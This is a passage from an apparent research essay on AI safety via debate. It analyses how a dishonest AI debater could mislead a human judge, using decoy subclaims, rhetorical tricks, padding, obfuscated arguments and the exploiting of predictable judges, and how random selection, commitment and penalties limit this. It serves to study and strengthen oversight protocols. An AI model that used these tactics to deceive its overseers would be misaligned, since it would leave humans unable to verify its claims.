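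The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They averaged 294 words per message, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

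This suggests that the 250-character limit in Barnes and colleagues' rules not only saves reading time but also prevents debaters from winning by sheer quantity, since it allows roughly 40 words. But an AI system writing about 55 words at a time was as persuasive as a coached champion, so Alice would still be very persuasive in short messages. Most of the effect on people's attitudes had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, but a judge picks a branch within minutes, before the effect would have time to fade.

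The participants in those conversations heard only one side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates with two sides. In each, one model accused the real culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on information given early, relying on logical fallacies, adding jargon or writing more. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

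Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent never got to point it out. They also kept only debates in which the rewrite moved at least one of six model judges toward that side and none away from it. These debates show that model judges can be swayed too, but not how often. Spotting the trick seemed to help judges resist it. About 30% of the judges could tell which side was using one, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. An honest debater who points out the trick might therefore undo part of its effect.

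Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of the time against 41%. This fits Barnes and colleagues' concern about who sets the framework. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

### Changing a verdict and changing where people look

Both experiments measured what people concluded, not which branch they would pick. Alice can steer the pick without being believed, because a decoy works when the judge distrusts the wrong subclaim. A sceptical judge who resists persuasion may therefore still be easy to steer, while a judge whom Alice has half convinced may still pick the right branch out of habit or thoroughness.

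These effects could matter a great deal if they did carry over. Suppose, only to illustrate the scale, that tricks like those of Liu and colleagues lowered a judge's hit rate by 8.6 points in every round, from 0.35 to 0.264. The chance of detection would fall from 0.53% to 0.13%, or from 5.4 times that of a uniform draw to 1.3 times.

Among judges of the detective stories who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. What judges focus on seems to affect their accuracy, although better judges may simply be more inclined to focus on physical evidence.

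The closest test of steering comes from accounting. Luippold, Kida and colleagues (2015), in *Managing audits to manage earnings*, asked auditors to search a company's financial statements for signs of error. The researchers had planted an error that let the company meet its earnings target. Management told some auditors that other accounts were risky. These accounts were either clean or contained errors that didn't affect earnings. Auditors were worst at finding the planted error when management had directed them to clean accounts, and best when it had directed them to accounts with other errors.

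In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009), the dissertation behind the article, the planted error understated pay by about $450,000, spread over selling and administrative costs. Only 32.9% of the auditors found it, compared with three out of four in a small pretest without any diversion. To explain how each kind of diversion worked, the dissertation suggests that an auditor who checks a supposedly risky account and finds it clean may assume that the rest is in order as well, while one who finds an error there may become suspicious and search harder.

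Alice's decoy would have to resemble the clean account, because it is useful to her only if it is true. If she drew the judge to a false subclaim, the debate would head toward a false leaf claim and she would probably lose. That kind of diversion hurt the auditors most, even though they were professionals trained to be sceptical. They could return to any page after a wasted search, which a judge in a recursive debate cannot do, but unlike the judge they had nobody to tell them that management was pointing the wrong way.

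## What an unpredictable pick guarantees

If the judge numbers the subclaims and rolls a die to pick one, nothing Alice writes, including decoys and confident advice, can change the odds. Treating a single split as a game shows how much this protects the judge. Alice divides a false claim into b subclaims, which must all be true for the claim to hold, and chooses exactly one to make false. The judge examines one subclaim, with no clue to which is false. For now, assume that the judge always recognises a false subclaim on examining it. Alice wins if the judge examines a true one.

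If the judge always examines the longest subclaim, Alice can reduce the chance of detection to zero by keeping the false one short. A subtler rule also fails if Alice can predict its choice from her own text, because she can redraft until it selects a true subclaim. The exception is a rule that detects the falsehood however she words it, but a judge with such a rule wouldn't need the protection of an unpredictable pick. Alice can learn to exploit a rule without being told what it is, because training rewards arguments that win, and an argument always wins if its flaw is in a subclaim the judge never examines.

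If the judge picks uniformly at random from four subclaims, the judge has a one in four chance of examining the false one wherever Alice puts it, even if she knows the odds in advance. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Alice puts the false subclaim in the last position, and the judge has only a 0.1 chance of examining it. Four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed a quarter, so no draw guarantees a better chance than the uniform one.

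Alice can enforce the same limit. If she places the flaw at random and leaves no clue, every rule the judge could adopt finds it a quarter of the time. In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) use "value" for the amount a player can secure in such a game even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. The value here is 1/b. Li and colleagues prove a version for any aggregation rule. Whatever odds the checker uses to pick a subclaim, some set of errors would overturn the parent claim but has at most a 1/ρ chance of containing the pick, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. When all the subclaims must be true, ρ is the number of subclaims.

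A guarantee of catching one in four of Alice's lies is modest. A judge with a hit rate of 0.35 does better, provided Alice can't lower that rate.

### When some flaws are harder to see

A judge can also pick the right subclaim and miss the flaw in it. Let s₁ be the chance that the judge spots a flaw in the first subclaim when examining it, s₂ the same for the second, and so on up to s_b. If the judge draws the first subclaim with probability p₁, a flaw there comes to light with probability p₁ × s₁. Alice will choose the position where this product is smallest. The judge's best reply is to make all the products equal, which means drawing each subclaim with a probability proportional to 1/s. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the common value is:

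guaranteed detection chance = 1 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_b)

No other rule guarantees a higher chance of finding the flaw, because Alice can place it using the same probabilities that the judge uses for the draw. Every subclaim the judge might examine then offers exactly the guaranteed chance of finding it.

If three subclaims have spotting chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the best draw picks them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The table compares this draw with some alternatives (arithmetic).

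| How the judge draws | Flaw in first (0.9) | Flaw in second (0.9) | Flaw in third (0.3) | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mostly the easy ones (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Always the hard one | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The best draw picks the hard subclaim three times as often as either easy one. A judge left to choose may well favor the easy ones, because examining an easy subclaim usually gives a clear answer. That preference is sensible if the flaw is an honest mistake, equally likely to be in any subclaim, because examining an easy subclaim then finds the flaw 30% of the time, against 18% for the best draw. The preference is a weakness only when somebody has chosen where to put the flaw.

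Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, analyse a larger version of this game, in which a seeker inspects several places for several hidden items and each place has its own detection probability. Their examples are police searching warehouses, where the building can affect how well sniffer dogs work, and auditors sending officials to recount votes at a few polling stations. With one item and one inspection, their game reduces to the one above.

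The formula changes a little if the searcher can keep looking. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) studies a game in which the hider wants to delay discovery for as long as possible. A natural strategy is to hide in each box with a probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability. These odds match Alice's if all boxes take equally long to search. They are sometimes optimal in the longer game, and in numerical work on two boxes they were always a decent approximation.

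The judge has to know the spotting chances to use this draw, and will probably know them only roughly. If the third chance is really 0.1, the same draw guarantees 0.06, which is still better than the 0.03 from an even draw. A bigger difficulty is that Alice writes the subclaims, so she has some control over the spotting chances. By making the third subclaim half as easy to judge, she lowers the best possible guarantee from 0.18 to about 0.11. If she can write a subclaim that the judge cannot judge at all, the guarantee is zero under any draw. The rules therefore have to exclude such subclaims. Li and colleagues let the aggregation rule reject a split that may be valid but is hard to verify, and a debate could likewise reject a split that contains an unjudgeable subclaim.

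Checking the hard subclaim more often can also make an honest Alice lose more debates. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true easy subclaims and 20% of true hard ones. An honest Alice then loses 8% of her debates under an even draw and about 13% under the draw of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The game above includes only missed flaws, so it leaves out these losses.

### A listener who can check one fact

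Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a self-interested speaker makes several claims and the listener has time to verify only one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs. The worker knows his record and wants to be hired either way. The employer can interview only one of the two former employers.

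In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener commits in advance to a rule that sets out what the speaker may say, which fact the listener checks after each statement, and whether the listener then accepts. The speaker says whatever gives him the best chance of being accepted. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that minimizes the probability of a wrong decision, which can be either rejecting a deserving speaker or accepting an undeserving one.

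They first prove a limit, which they call the L-principle. Compare a worker who did well in both jobs with one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. If the worker who did well in both makes his best case and the employer turns him down, that is a mistake. If the employer hires him after checking the first job, the worker who did well only in that job could have made the same case and been hired too. If the employer checks the second job instead, the same is true of the worker who did well only in the second. Each possible response leads to at least one mistake, so the three workers' probabilities of a wrong decision add up to at least 1.

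So if the employer never turns away the good worker, one of the two flawed workers succeeds at least half the time, which is the 1/b limit with b equal to 2. The employer can improve on this only by sometimes turning away the good worker. An employer who rejected a third of all applicants outright, checked the first job for another third, and checked the second job for the rest would make a mistake on each of the three workers a third of the time. A debate run this way would expose a false claim two times in three, but an honest Alice would also lose a third of her debates (arithmetic).

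When there are two facts, the listener never needs a random device more elaborate than a fair coin, and the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Some problems don't need the coin. Suppose a request deserves approval if two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. Asking the speaker to prove that one score is at least 2/3 gives the wrong decision one time in six, compared with one time in four when the listener asks for both scores and checks one by coin toss.

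The coin does help when one fact means nothing without the other. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. If each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, any predictable rule makes at least 9 mistakes over the 100 combinations, while a coin toss makes 5. The coin also helps when a claim requires at least two of three facts to hold. The speaker names two facts and the listener checks one at random. This rule is wrong in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 for the best predictable rule.

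The speaker's message matters because the check can refute it. Interviewing one witness can't show whether the two witnesses disagree, but it can show that the lawyer was lying if he has already said what each of them saw. Alice's subclaims serve the same purpose in a debate, because she has to commit to all of them before anyone examines one.

Randomness is worth more in a debate than Glazer and Rubinstein's averages suggest, because they assume the speaker can't control the facts, and a debater can. In the hiring example, if all four possible records are equally common, always checking the first job is wrong a quarter of the time, as often as tossing a coin to choose which job to check (arithmetic). The fixed rule hires everyone who did well only in the first job, but workers can't change their past to take advantage of it. If a debate uses a fixed rule, Alice can move her flaw to the subclaim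 that nobody checks.

Glazer and Rubinstein also asked whether the listener would want to abandon the rule after hearing the speaker. They found an optimal strategy for the speaker under which the listener still does best by following the rule, even without having committed to it. When the rule is to check either fact with equal probability, the speaker's lies are as likely to concern one as the other, so the listener has no reason to prefer either. This may reassure a judge tempted to override the draw, but it depends on the speaker spreading his lies evenly, and Alice has no reason to do that once she can predict the judge's overrides.

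### Letting the speaker set the odds

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has to make a yes-or-no decision with as few errors as possible. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, ask when a listener who checks one fact can learn all of them. Their speaker's reward, which may be a salary rather than a yes, depends on what the listener believes after the check.

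In the paper's main example, a firm wants to know how good a programmer is at mathematics and coding, but can test only one skill. The candidate wants the firm to believe the sum of his two scores is as high as possible. The firm lets him choose the probability of each test, and he is supposed to make the probabilities proportional to his scores. A candidate with 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding would ask for the mathematics test with probability 0.75. If he takes that test and scores 0.6, the firm can infer his coding score of 0.2 without testing it.

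Suppose he tries to look better at coding by asking for even odds, which means claiming equal scores. Half the time, the firm sees his mathematics score of 0.6 and credits him with a total of 1.2. The other half, it sees his coding score of 0.2 and credits him with 0.4. The average is 0.8, his true total, so the lie gains him nothing. Carroll and Egorov prove that when the total value is the sum of the facts' values, only these proportional odds let the listener learn everything.

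The method fails when the facts are valuable mainly in combination. Suppose the firm pays for the lower of the two scores. Somebody with a perfect score in one skill and zero in the other would like to claim perfect scores in both. The firm must always test coding to deter the person who can't code, and always test mathematics to deter the one who can't do mathematics, but it can test only one skill. An argument in which every subclaim must be true is an extreme case, because three true subclaims are worth nothing if the fourth is false. Letting Alice set the odds in such an argument would be no better than letting her pick the branch herself.

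How far this negative result applies to debate depends on what Alice gains by being honest. A weak job candidate gains little by admitting his weakness. But if Alice can choose which answer to defend, knows the right one and faces a judge who makes no mistakes, she does better by being honest, because the right answer always wins and the wrong one wins only three times in four under a uniform draw over four subclaims. Her position is closer to the weak candidate's if she is defending work she has already done, such as a program with a bug. Admitting the bug may mean losing, which is worse than a three in four chance of winning by hiding it.

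A debate's designers can change those rewards, whereas Carroll and Egorov's listener has to take them as given. Suppose an undetected lie earns Alice 1 point, an admission earns her nothing, and a quarter of lies are detected. The penalty for a detected lie must then be more than 3 points for lying to score worse on average than admitting. Honest debaters would sometimes be penalized too. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true subclaims, a 3-point penalty would reduce an honest Alice's average score from 0.95 to 0.80 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3). Carroll and Egorov mention related work by Azar and Micali, in which a listener who can set the rewards freely gets an approximately true answer by verifying a single component.

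Two other assumptions hold less well in a debate. Carroll and Egorov assume that the speaker knows all the facts about himself, but an Alice with an obfuscated argument couldn't reveal her flaw even if she wanted to. They also assume that checks are exact. An earlier version of their paper works through an example with slightly noisy checks, where the listener could still learn almost everything if the speaker's choice of odds conveyed the information. Neither economic model has an opponent like Bob, who might volunteer useful information to the listener.

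### Fixing the argument before the draw

The 1/b guarantee holds only if Alice finishes the split before anybody knows which subclaim the judge will examine. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she writes out all the subclaims and her answer to each before Bob draws one. If he drew first, she would put the flaw in another subclaim and the chance of detection would be zero. She may know the odds beforehand, as the speakers in both economic models do, but not the result.

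Changes after the draw do similar damage. If Alice may withdraw her split once and submit another, she will do so only when the draw lands on the flaw. The draw then has to land on the flaw twice to catch it, so the chance of catching it falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16 (1/4 × 1/4). The record therefore has to include whatever she could later reinterpret, such as the definitions of her terms and the documents she relies on.

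The draw also has to be unpredictable. A judge who thinks of a number between one and four may have a favourite. If that judge says "three" half the time and each other number a sixth of the time, the guarantee falls to one in six. A language model that picks a number may be similarly biased. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can calculate every pick in advance.

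Letting one debater make the draw is risky if nobody can check it, because even Bob has a reason to steer it when Alice is honest. Instead, each debater could seal a number from 0 to 3 after Alice commits to her subclaims. They then open both numbers, add them, and use the remainder after dividing by 4 to pick the subclaim. If at least one debater chose uniformly at random and neither could see the other's number, all four subclaims are equally likely. A debater who refuses to open a number has to lose, since otherwise whoever opens second could back out of an unwelcome result. If the debaters cooperate, they can still choose the outcome, which is a reason for the judge to add a third number by rolling a die.

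The judge must then accept the result of the roll. If the judge rerolls whenever the die lands on something dull, such as the clause about the bridge's foundation depths, the judge is back to choosing the branch, and Alice can plan for those choices.

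## How the chance of finding a flaw falls with branching and depth

Alice can't lower the one in four chance that a fair die gives the judge at each split. But a debate in the running example needs five correct rolls in a row, so it reaches the false leaf claim only one time in 1,024. With b subclaims at each split and d rounds, the chance is:

detection chance = (1/b)^d = 1/b^d

Since b^d is also the number of leaf claims, the five rolls pick one leaf claim at random from the whole argument. Beyond that number, the shape of the tree doesn't affect the odds, as long as all branches at a split have the same number of leaf claims. Ten rounds with two subclaims each, five with four and two with thirty-two all give 1,024 leaf claims, so if only one is false, a random debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at it.

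Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a simple way to split up a long computation. Alice claims that every step is correct, then makes the same claim about each half. Bob picks one half, and they repeat the process until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a computation of a million steps. Bob can reach an error in those 20 picks if he knows where it is, but if he picks at random, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million. With random picks, each extra round doubles the length of the computation that a debate can cover and halves the chance of finding a flaw in it.

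### Repeating the debate

The judge can hold more than one debate about the same argument. The chance that n independent debates all miss the flaw is (1 − 1/1,024)^n. The judge needs 710 debates for a 50% chance of finding the flaw and 3,067 for a 95% chance. Holding 1,024 debates, as many as there are leaf claims, gives only a 63% chance because some debates reach the same leaf claims as earlier ones.

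If Alice wrote out the whole argument, the judge could have a 95% chance of finding the flaw by reading 973 of the leaf claims, since no claim would come up twice. Reaching 95% through random debates takes about three times as many rulings. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving told a reader that one could always follow every branch instead of choosing among them, but that this would take exponential work. Repeated random debates end up taking even more work than that.

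Choosing leaf claims more cleverly doesn't help much in the worst case. Li and colleagues prove this for a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob. The checker sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers and can talk to Alice, but it can learn whether a leaf claim is true only by asking a human. If the checker asks about m leaf claims and the argument holds only when every subclaim is true, there is always a false argument for which its acceptance rate differs from its rate for a true one by at most m/b^d. With 20 questions in the running example, the difference is at most 2 percentage points. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the argument is true or false, therefore needs at least 922 questions in that example.

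The proof treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time. A judge who knows the field or notices an odd phrase has information about the leaf claims without having asked about them. The limit doesn't apply to that kind of knowledge, so a judge who picks the branches can do better than the limit allows, while random selection can't.

### More than one flaw

So far, we have assumed that Alice's argument contains only one false leaf claim. If instead m of the b subclaims under every false claim are false, a random pick hits one of them with probability m/b, and the chance of detection over d levels is (m/b)^d. The table shows these chances for the running example (arithmetic).

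| False subclaims at each split | False leaf claims | Detection chance | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.10% | 3,067 |
| 2 of 4 | 32 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 3 of 4 | 243 | 24% | 12 |
| 4 of 4 | 1,024 | 100% | 1 |

A random debate in an even tree is equally likely to end at any leaf claim, so the chance of finding a flaw is the share of leaf claims that are false, wherever they sit. If all 32 false leaf claims are under the same first-level subclaim, the chance is still 1 in 32. If a judge picked the branches, the arrangement would matter a great deal, because the debate would miss all 32 errors if they were in a branch the judge never picked.

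Random picks are therefore much more likely to catch careless arguments than careful lies. A debater who gets 3% of the details wrong loses about one debate in 32, while one who gets everything right except for a single deliberate falsehood loses one in 1,024. Training that relied on random picks alone would probably remove careless errors first and leave single, well-placed falsehoods.

### Uneven trees

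Real arguments rarely split into equal parts. Suppose Alice supports a claim with two subclaims. The first is a leaf claim, which the judge can decide directly, and the second rests on nine other leaf claims. If a coin toss selects the subclaim and an even draw then selects among the nine, the first subclaim is chosen half the time and each of the nine 1/18 of the time (1/2 × 1/9). Drawing directly from all ten leaf claims would give each a 1/10 chance. If Alice knows that the draw is even at each split, she puts the flaw among the nine, and the chance of detecting it falls from 10% to 5.6%.

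She can gain far more by designing the tree around the flaw. In the running example, she could make three of the four subclaims at each split plain facts that the judge can check at once, and split only the fourth. After five rounds, the argument has 16 leaf claims instead of 1,024, few enough for a person to read in minutes. But a random debate reaches each of the four deepest claims only one time in 1,024, so it is no more likely to find a flaw there than in the full tree (arithmetic).

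Drawing over leaf claims would fix this. At each split, the judge would weight every branch by the number of leaf claims under it, so the large branch in the first example would have a 9/10 chance and the lone leaf claim 1/10. But nobody knows these numbers during a debate because, as Li and colleagues note, the debaters usually generate the tree as they go and never write the branches that nobody picks.

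If the judge asked Alice how large each branch would be, she would report a small number for the flawed one. Making her lose if she ever needs more leaf claims than she declared would stop this, but she could still pad the sound branches with trivial truths. If she adds 990 of these to an argument with ten leaf claims, a draw over leaf claims finds the flaw one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten. Padding inside a sound branch doesn't affect a draw that picks evenly among the branches at each split.

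So Alice can exploit either draw, by placing the flaw beneath many splits in one case and by surrounding it with filler in the other. The size of the largest argument the rules allow limits how far she can reduce the chance of finding the flaw. With at most five rounds and four subclaims per split, the worst-case chance is 1 in 1,024 under both draws, however short the argument she presents. If a question needs only 16 leaf claims, the rules should allow only two rounds with four subclaims per split, which raises the worst-case chance to 1 in 16.

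### Flaws that neither debater can find

These odds matter most when Bob, the honest debater, has to guess. Barnes and colleagues describe two such cases. In the first, the debaters disagree about whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. Producing such a string, called a witness, would settle the question, but neither debater has one. Bob has only a general argument that a witness must exist. The dishonest debater claims there is none and splits the claim into cases, such as strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1. If Bob picks a random half each time, the debate almost never reaches a witness.

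The RSA-2048 argument is of this kind, with a prime factor as the witness. An invented example with a four-digit padlock shows the odds on a smaller scale. Alice claims that no code opens the padlock and splits the codes by their first digit, then by their second, and so on. Bob guesses one digit per round. After four rounds, the judge tries the one remaining code, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the padlock.

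Alice doesn't need a question that comes with a search built in. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for turning any false claim into an argument of this kind. Take the claim that the old road bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, and suppose nobody has ever counted its rivets. Alice offers two subclaims:

- The bridge has an even number of rivets.
- If the bridge has an even number of rivets, it can carry 40-tonne lorries.

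Together, the two subclaims imply her claim. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the first subclaim is false if the number of rivets is odd, and the second is false if it is even. Exactly one is false, and nobody can say which without counting the rivets.

The later splits take a slightly different form, so that a true subclaim never gets a false part. To support a subclaim X, Alice picks another statement B that nobody can confirm or rule out. She claims first that B implies X, and second that if B implies X, then X is true. If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false, which is the first if B is true and the second if B is false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 leaf claims. Exactly one is false, and it could be any of them.

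No sensible judge would accept an argument about rivets, so Alice would have to find relevant-sounding facts that neither debater can settle, and she would need a new one for each split. Barnes has since become less sure that this can be done for every claim. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said her method of constructing such arguments would quite plausibly fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together.

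In Barnes and colleagues' second case, Alice claims 1,008 items where there are 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly over both halves of the range, so the argument contains several errors instead of one. If there are about k errors, each random choice of a half loses about half of those that remain, so roughly one is left after log₂(k) rounds. For an excess of 8, that takes three rounds. Each further round has an even chance of losing the last error. If the debaters have to halve the range ten times before they can count exactly, the chance that this error is still in the chosen range after the last seven rounds is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. The rule for even trees gives the same result, since 8 errors in 1,024 small ranges is also 0.8%.

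For this to work, Alice needs good estimates and a small lie. If her estimates for the two halves are badly off, she will commit to counts that are too high in one half and too low in the other, which gives Bob more errors to find. If she claimed 1,512 items, with one too many in half of the 1,024 small ranges, a random debate would catch her half the time.

### Which arguments random picks can check

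By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded from cases like these that if people can't rely on debaters to find flaws, they can trust an argument only when picking branches at random would have found a flaw if the argument were wrong. An argument can meet this condition by being small enough for random picks to find even a single flaw, or by being robust, meaning that it holds unless many of its parts are false. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

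How small an argument must be depends on how many debates the developers can run. If they can run 3,067 debates about each argument, they can check one with 1,024 leaf claims. An argument with ten rounds of four branches each has about a million leaf claims and needs 3.1 million debates for the same confidence (arithmetic). Debate could still help people check arguments too long to read, but only if the arguments are short compared with the total computation used in training.

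A judge who picks branches better than chance can check deeper arguments with the same number of debates. With a hit rate of 0.5 in every round, the chance of detecting a flaw after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, the same as for a random draw from four branches after five rounds. That judge could check an argument with about a million leaf claims as thoroughly as random picks check one with about a thousand. A hit rate of 0.35 keeps the chance above 1 in 1,024 for only six rounds, one more than the random draw. If Alice lowers the judge's hit rate to 0.2, the judge can cover only four rounds.

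In the 2025 discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said that an argument could make up for its fragility by being compact, and that the important thing was how quickly a debate produces evidence about which debater is dishonest as it explores the tree. By that measure, one random debate in the running example yields very little evidence.

She also described a way to accept more arguments than the 2020 rule allows. Some arguments are large and fragile, but the debaters understand them well enough that they would quickly find a flawed branch if there were one. One example is the proof that a primality test works, because mathematicians have concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed step is right. No such shortcut is known for the intervals in which Alice claims RSA-2048 has no factor. A protocol that could distinguish these two kinds of argument could accept the first kind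 without searching it at random, but nobody has found a reliable way to distinguish them.

### What a low detection chance does to training

Debate training only has to reward honesty more than lying on average. If the judge makes no mistakes, even a small chance of catching a lie is enough in theory, because an honest Alice always wins and a lying one occasionally loses. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with uniform random picks, the difference in average reward is only 1/b^d, so developers would expect to run about b^d debates before seeing one in which Bob catches a flaw. In the running example, Alice would on average be rewarded for 1,023 lies before losing once.

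Heavier penalties are the obvious remedy. Suppose again that an undetected lie earns Alice 1 point and an admission nothing, and let a detected lie cost her L points. If p is the detection chance, lying does worse than admitting when p × L is greater than 1 − p. The penalty must therefore satisfy:

L > (1 − p)/p = b^d − 1

For a single split into four, this was 3 points. In the running example, Alice must lose more than 1,023 times what she could gain (arithmetic).

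Such a penalty is hard to build into training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate with payoffs between −1 and 1, a common way to keep rewards manageable. If Alice loses the full 1 point for a detected lie, she can gain at most about 0.001 for winning. Her rewards would then barely vary, except for a rare and very large loss.

The penalty calculation also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge gets 5% of leaf claims wrong, whether they are true or false. An honest Alice with a true claim then loses 5% of her debates. A lying Alice loses 5.09%, because she too nearly always ends up defending a true leaf claim. If the penalty is below about 18.65 points, lying still scores better than admitting the claim is false. If it is above 19, an honest Alice does better by giving up a true claim than by defending it. These limits are far below 1,023 because most losses now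 come from the judge's mistakes, which affect honest and dishonest debaters almost equally. The developers would have to know the judge's error rate very precisely to set a penalty between 18.65 and 19. If the rate were 6% instead of 5%, the upper limit would drop to about 15.7, and honest debaters would do better to concede at every penalty in the original range.

### How judge error drowns the signal

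One lost debate is enough to show that Alice lied if the judge is perfect, but it is almost no evidence if the judge is wrong 5% of the time. In that case, the developers have to compare how often debaters lose. Over 100,000 debates, an honest Alice loses about 5,000 and a lying Alice about 5,088. The difference of 88 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 69, which is how much luck alone typically moves the honest total up or down.

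If e is the judge's error rate, the number of debates after which the difference equals one standard error is:

n = e(1 − e) × b^(2d) / (1 − 2e)²

For the running example, this gives about 61,500 debates. Even that many provide only weak evidence, because an honest debater would do at least this badly about one time in six by chance. A difference of two standard errors, a common minimum in research, requires about 246,000 debates. The table compares this with a perfect judge for trees with four subclaims per split (arithmetic).

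| Rounds | Leaf claims | Perfect judge: debates for a 95% chance of catching the flaw | Judge wrong 5% of the time: debates for a difference of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 191 | 240 |
| 4 | 256 | 766 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,067 | 61,500 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 12,270 | 984,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 3.1 million | 64 billion |

An extra round multiplies the number of debates needed by about 4 with a perfect judge and by 16 with an imperfect one. The factor is 16 because the extra round shrinks the difference to be detected to a quarter, and the number of debates needed grows with the inverse square of that difference.

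Weak signals add up over a long training run, so training can respond to differences too small to notice in a single batch of debates. But it also responds to every other small advantage. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, nearly 100 times the 0.09 points that separate the honest Alice from the lying one here. Leaf claims should be much harder to distort than whole detective stories, but if a trick had even a hundredth of that effect on verdicts about leaf claims, training would reward it about as strongly as it rewards honesty.

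Having several people rule on each leaf claim and taking the majority reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the judges tend to make. If three judges each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The number of debates then falls from 61,500 to about 7,800, or 23,300 individual rulings.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used majority votes of this kind in a small trial of prover-estimator debate, but the rewards were still too noisy to learn from. They trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long reading passages, and had stronger models check each leaf claim several times. The accuracy of the model playing Bob stayed around 60%. The model playing Alice barely changed, and its subclaims often drifted from the claim they were meant to support. Training the largest model for 120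 rounds took four days.

The trial is weak evidence about random selection, because Alice picked the branches, the trees were shallow and nobody planted hidden flaws. The models may also have been too small for the task. But learning failed under conditions much easier than finding a single flaw among 1,024 leaf claims. Guan and Hou recommend making the verdicts on leaf claims consistent before training on them. In the running example, lowering the judge's error rate from 5% to 1% would cut the number of debates from 61,500 to about 10,800. Removing one round of splitting instead would cut it to 3,800, but the argument could then be only a quarter as large.

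## Sampling by how much each subclaim matters

In the running example, one false leaf claim makes the whole argument fail. A conclusion that rests on dozens of studies can survive a few bad ones. If such a conclusion is false, many of the studies behind it must be wrong, so a random draw is more likely to find a bad one. Li and colleagues' protocol relies on this. Bob calculates how easily a few errors could overturn Alice's argument. If it passes that test, he draws a subclaim at random, with odds that reflect how much each one matters, and doesn't have to find the flaw himself.

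### One round with 99 papers

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice is an AI agent that has carried out a research project in social science. One claim in her paper is that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed beforehand to accept this if a majority of the published papers on the question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers. A round then goes as follows:

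1. Alice lists the 99 papers as subclaims and answers each one. She says that 66 support the assumption and 33 don't. Under the agreed rule, her answers must add up to the result she has claimed, or she loses at once.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is high if a few errors could overturn the result. If it is above a limit that the developers set in advance, Alice loses at once.
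3. If she passes, Bob draws one paper, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The next round is about Alice's answer for that paper.

The debate ends as usual, with a person ruling on the leaf claim.

With 99 papers of equal weight, at most 49 support the assumption if it isn't justified, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 favourable entries are false. Bob ignores the other 33 entries, because a mistake there would mean she has more support than she claimed. He picks one of the 66 uniformly at random, so his chance of picking a false entry is at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity is the inverse, 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use exact fractions of the literature instead of whole papers and get 1/4 and 4.

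If Alice counts only 50 papers in favour, one false entry can hide a lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The sensitivity is then 50, so with a limit of 4 she loses before anyone opens a paper. The table shows how the odds change with the number of papers she counts. The last column is for a five-round debate in which every claim rests on 99 subclaims and she counts the same number in favour each time (arithmetic).

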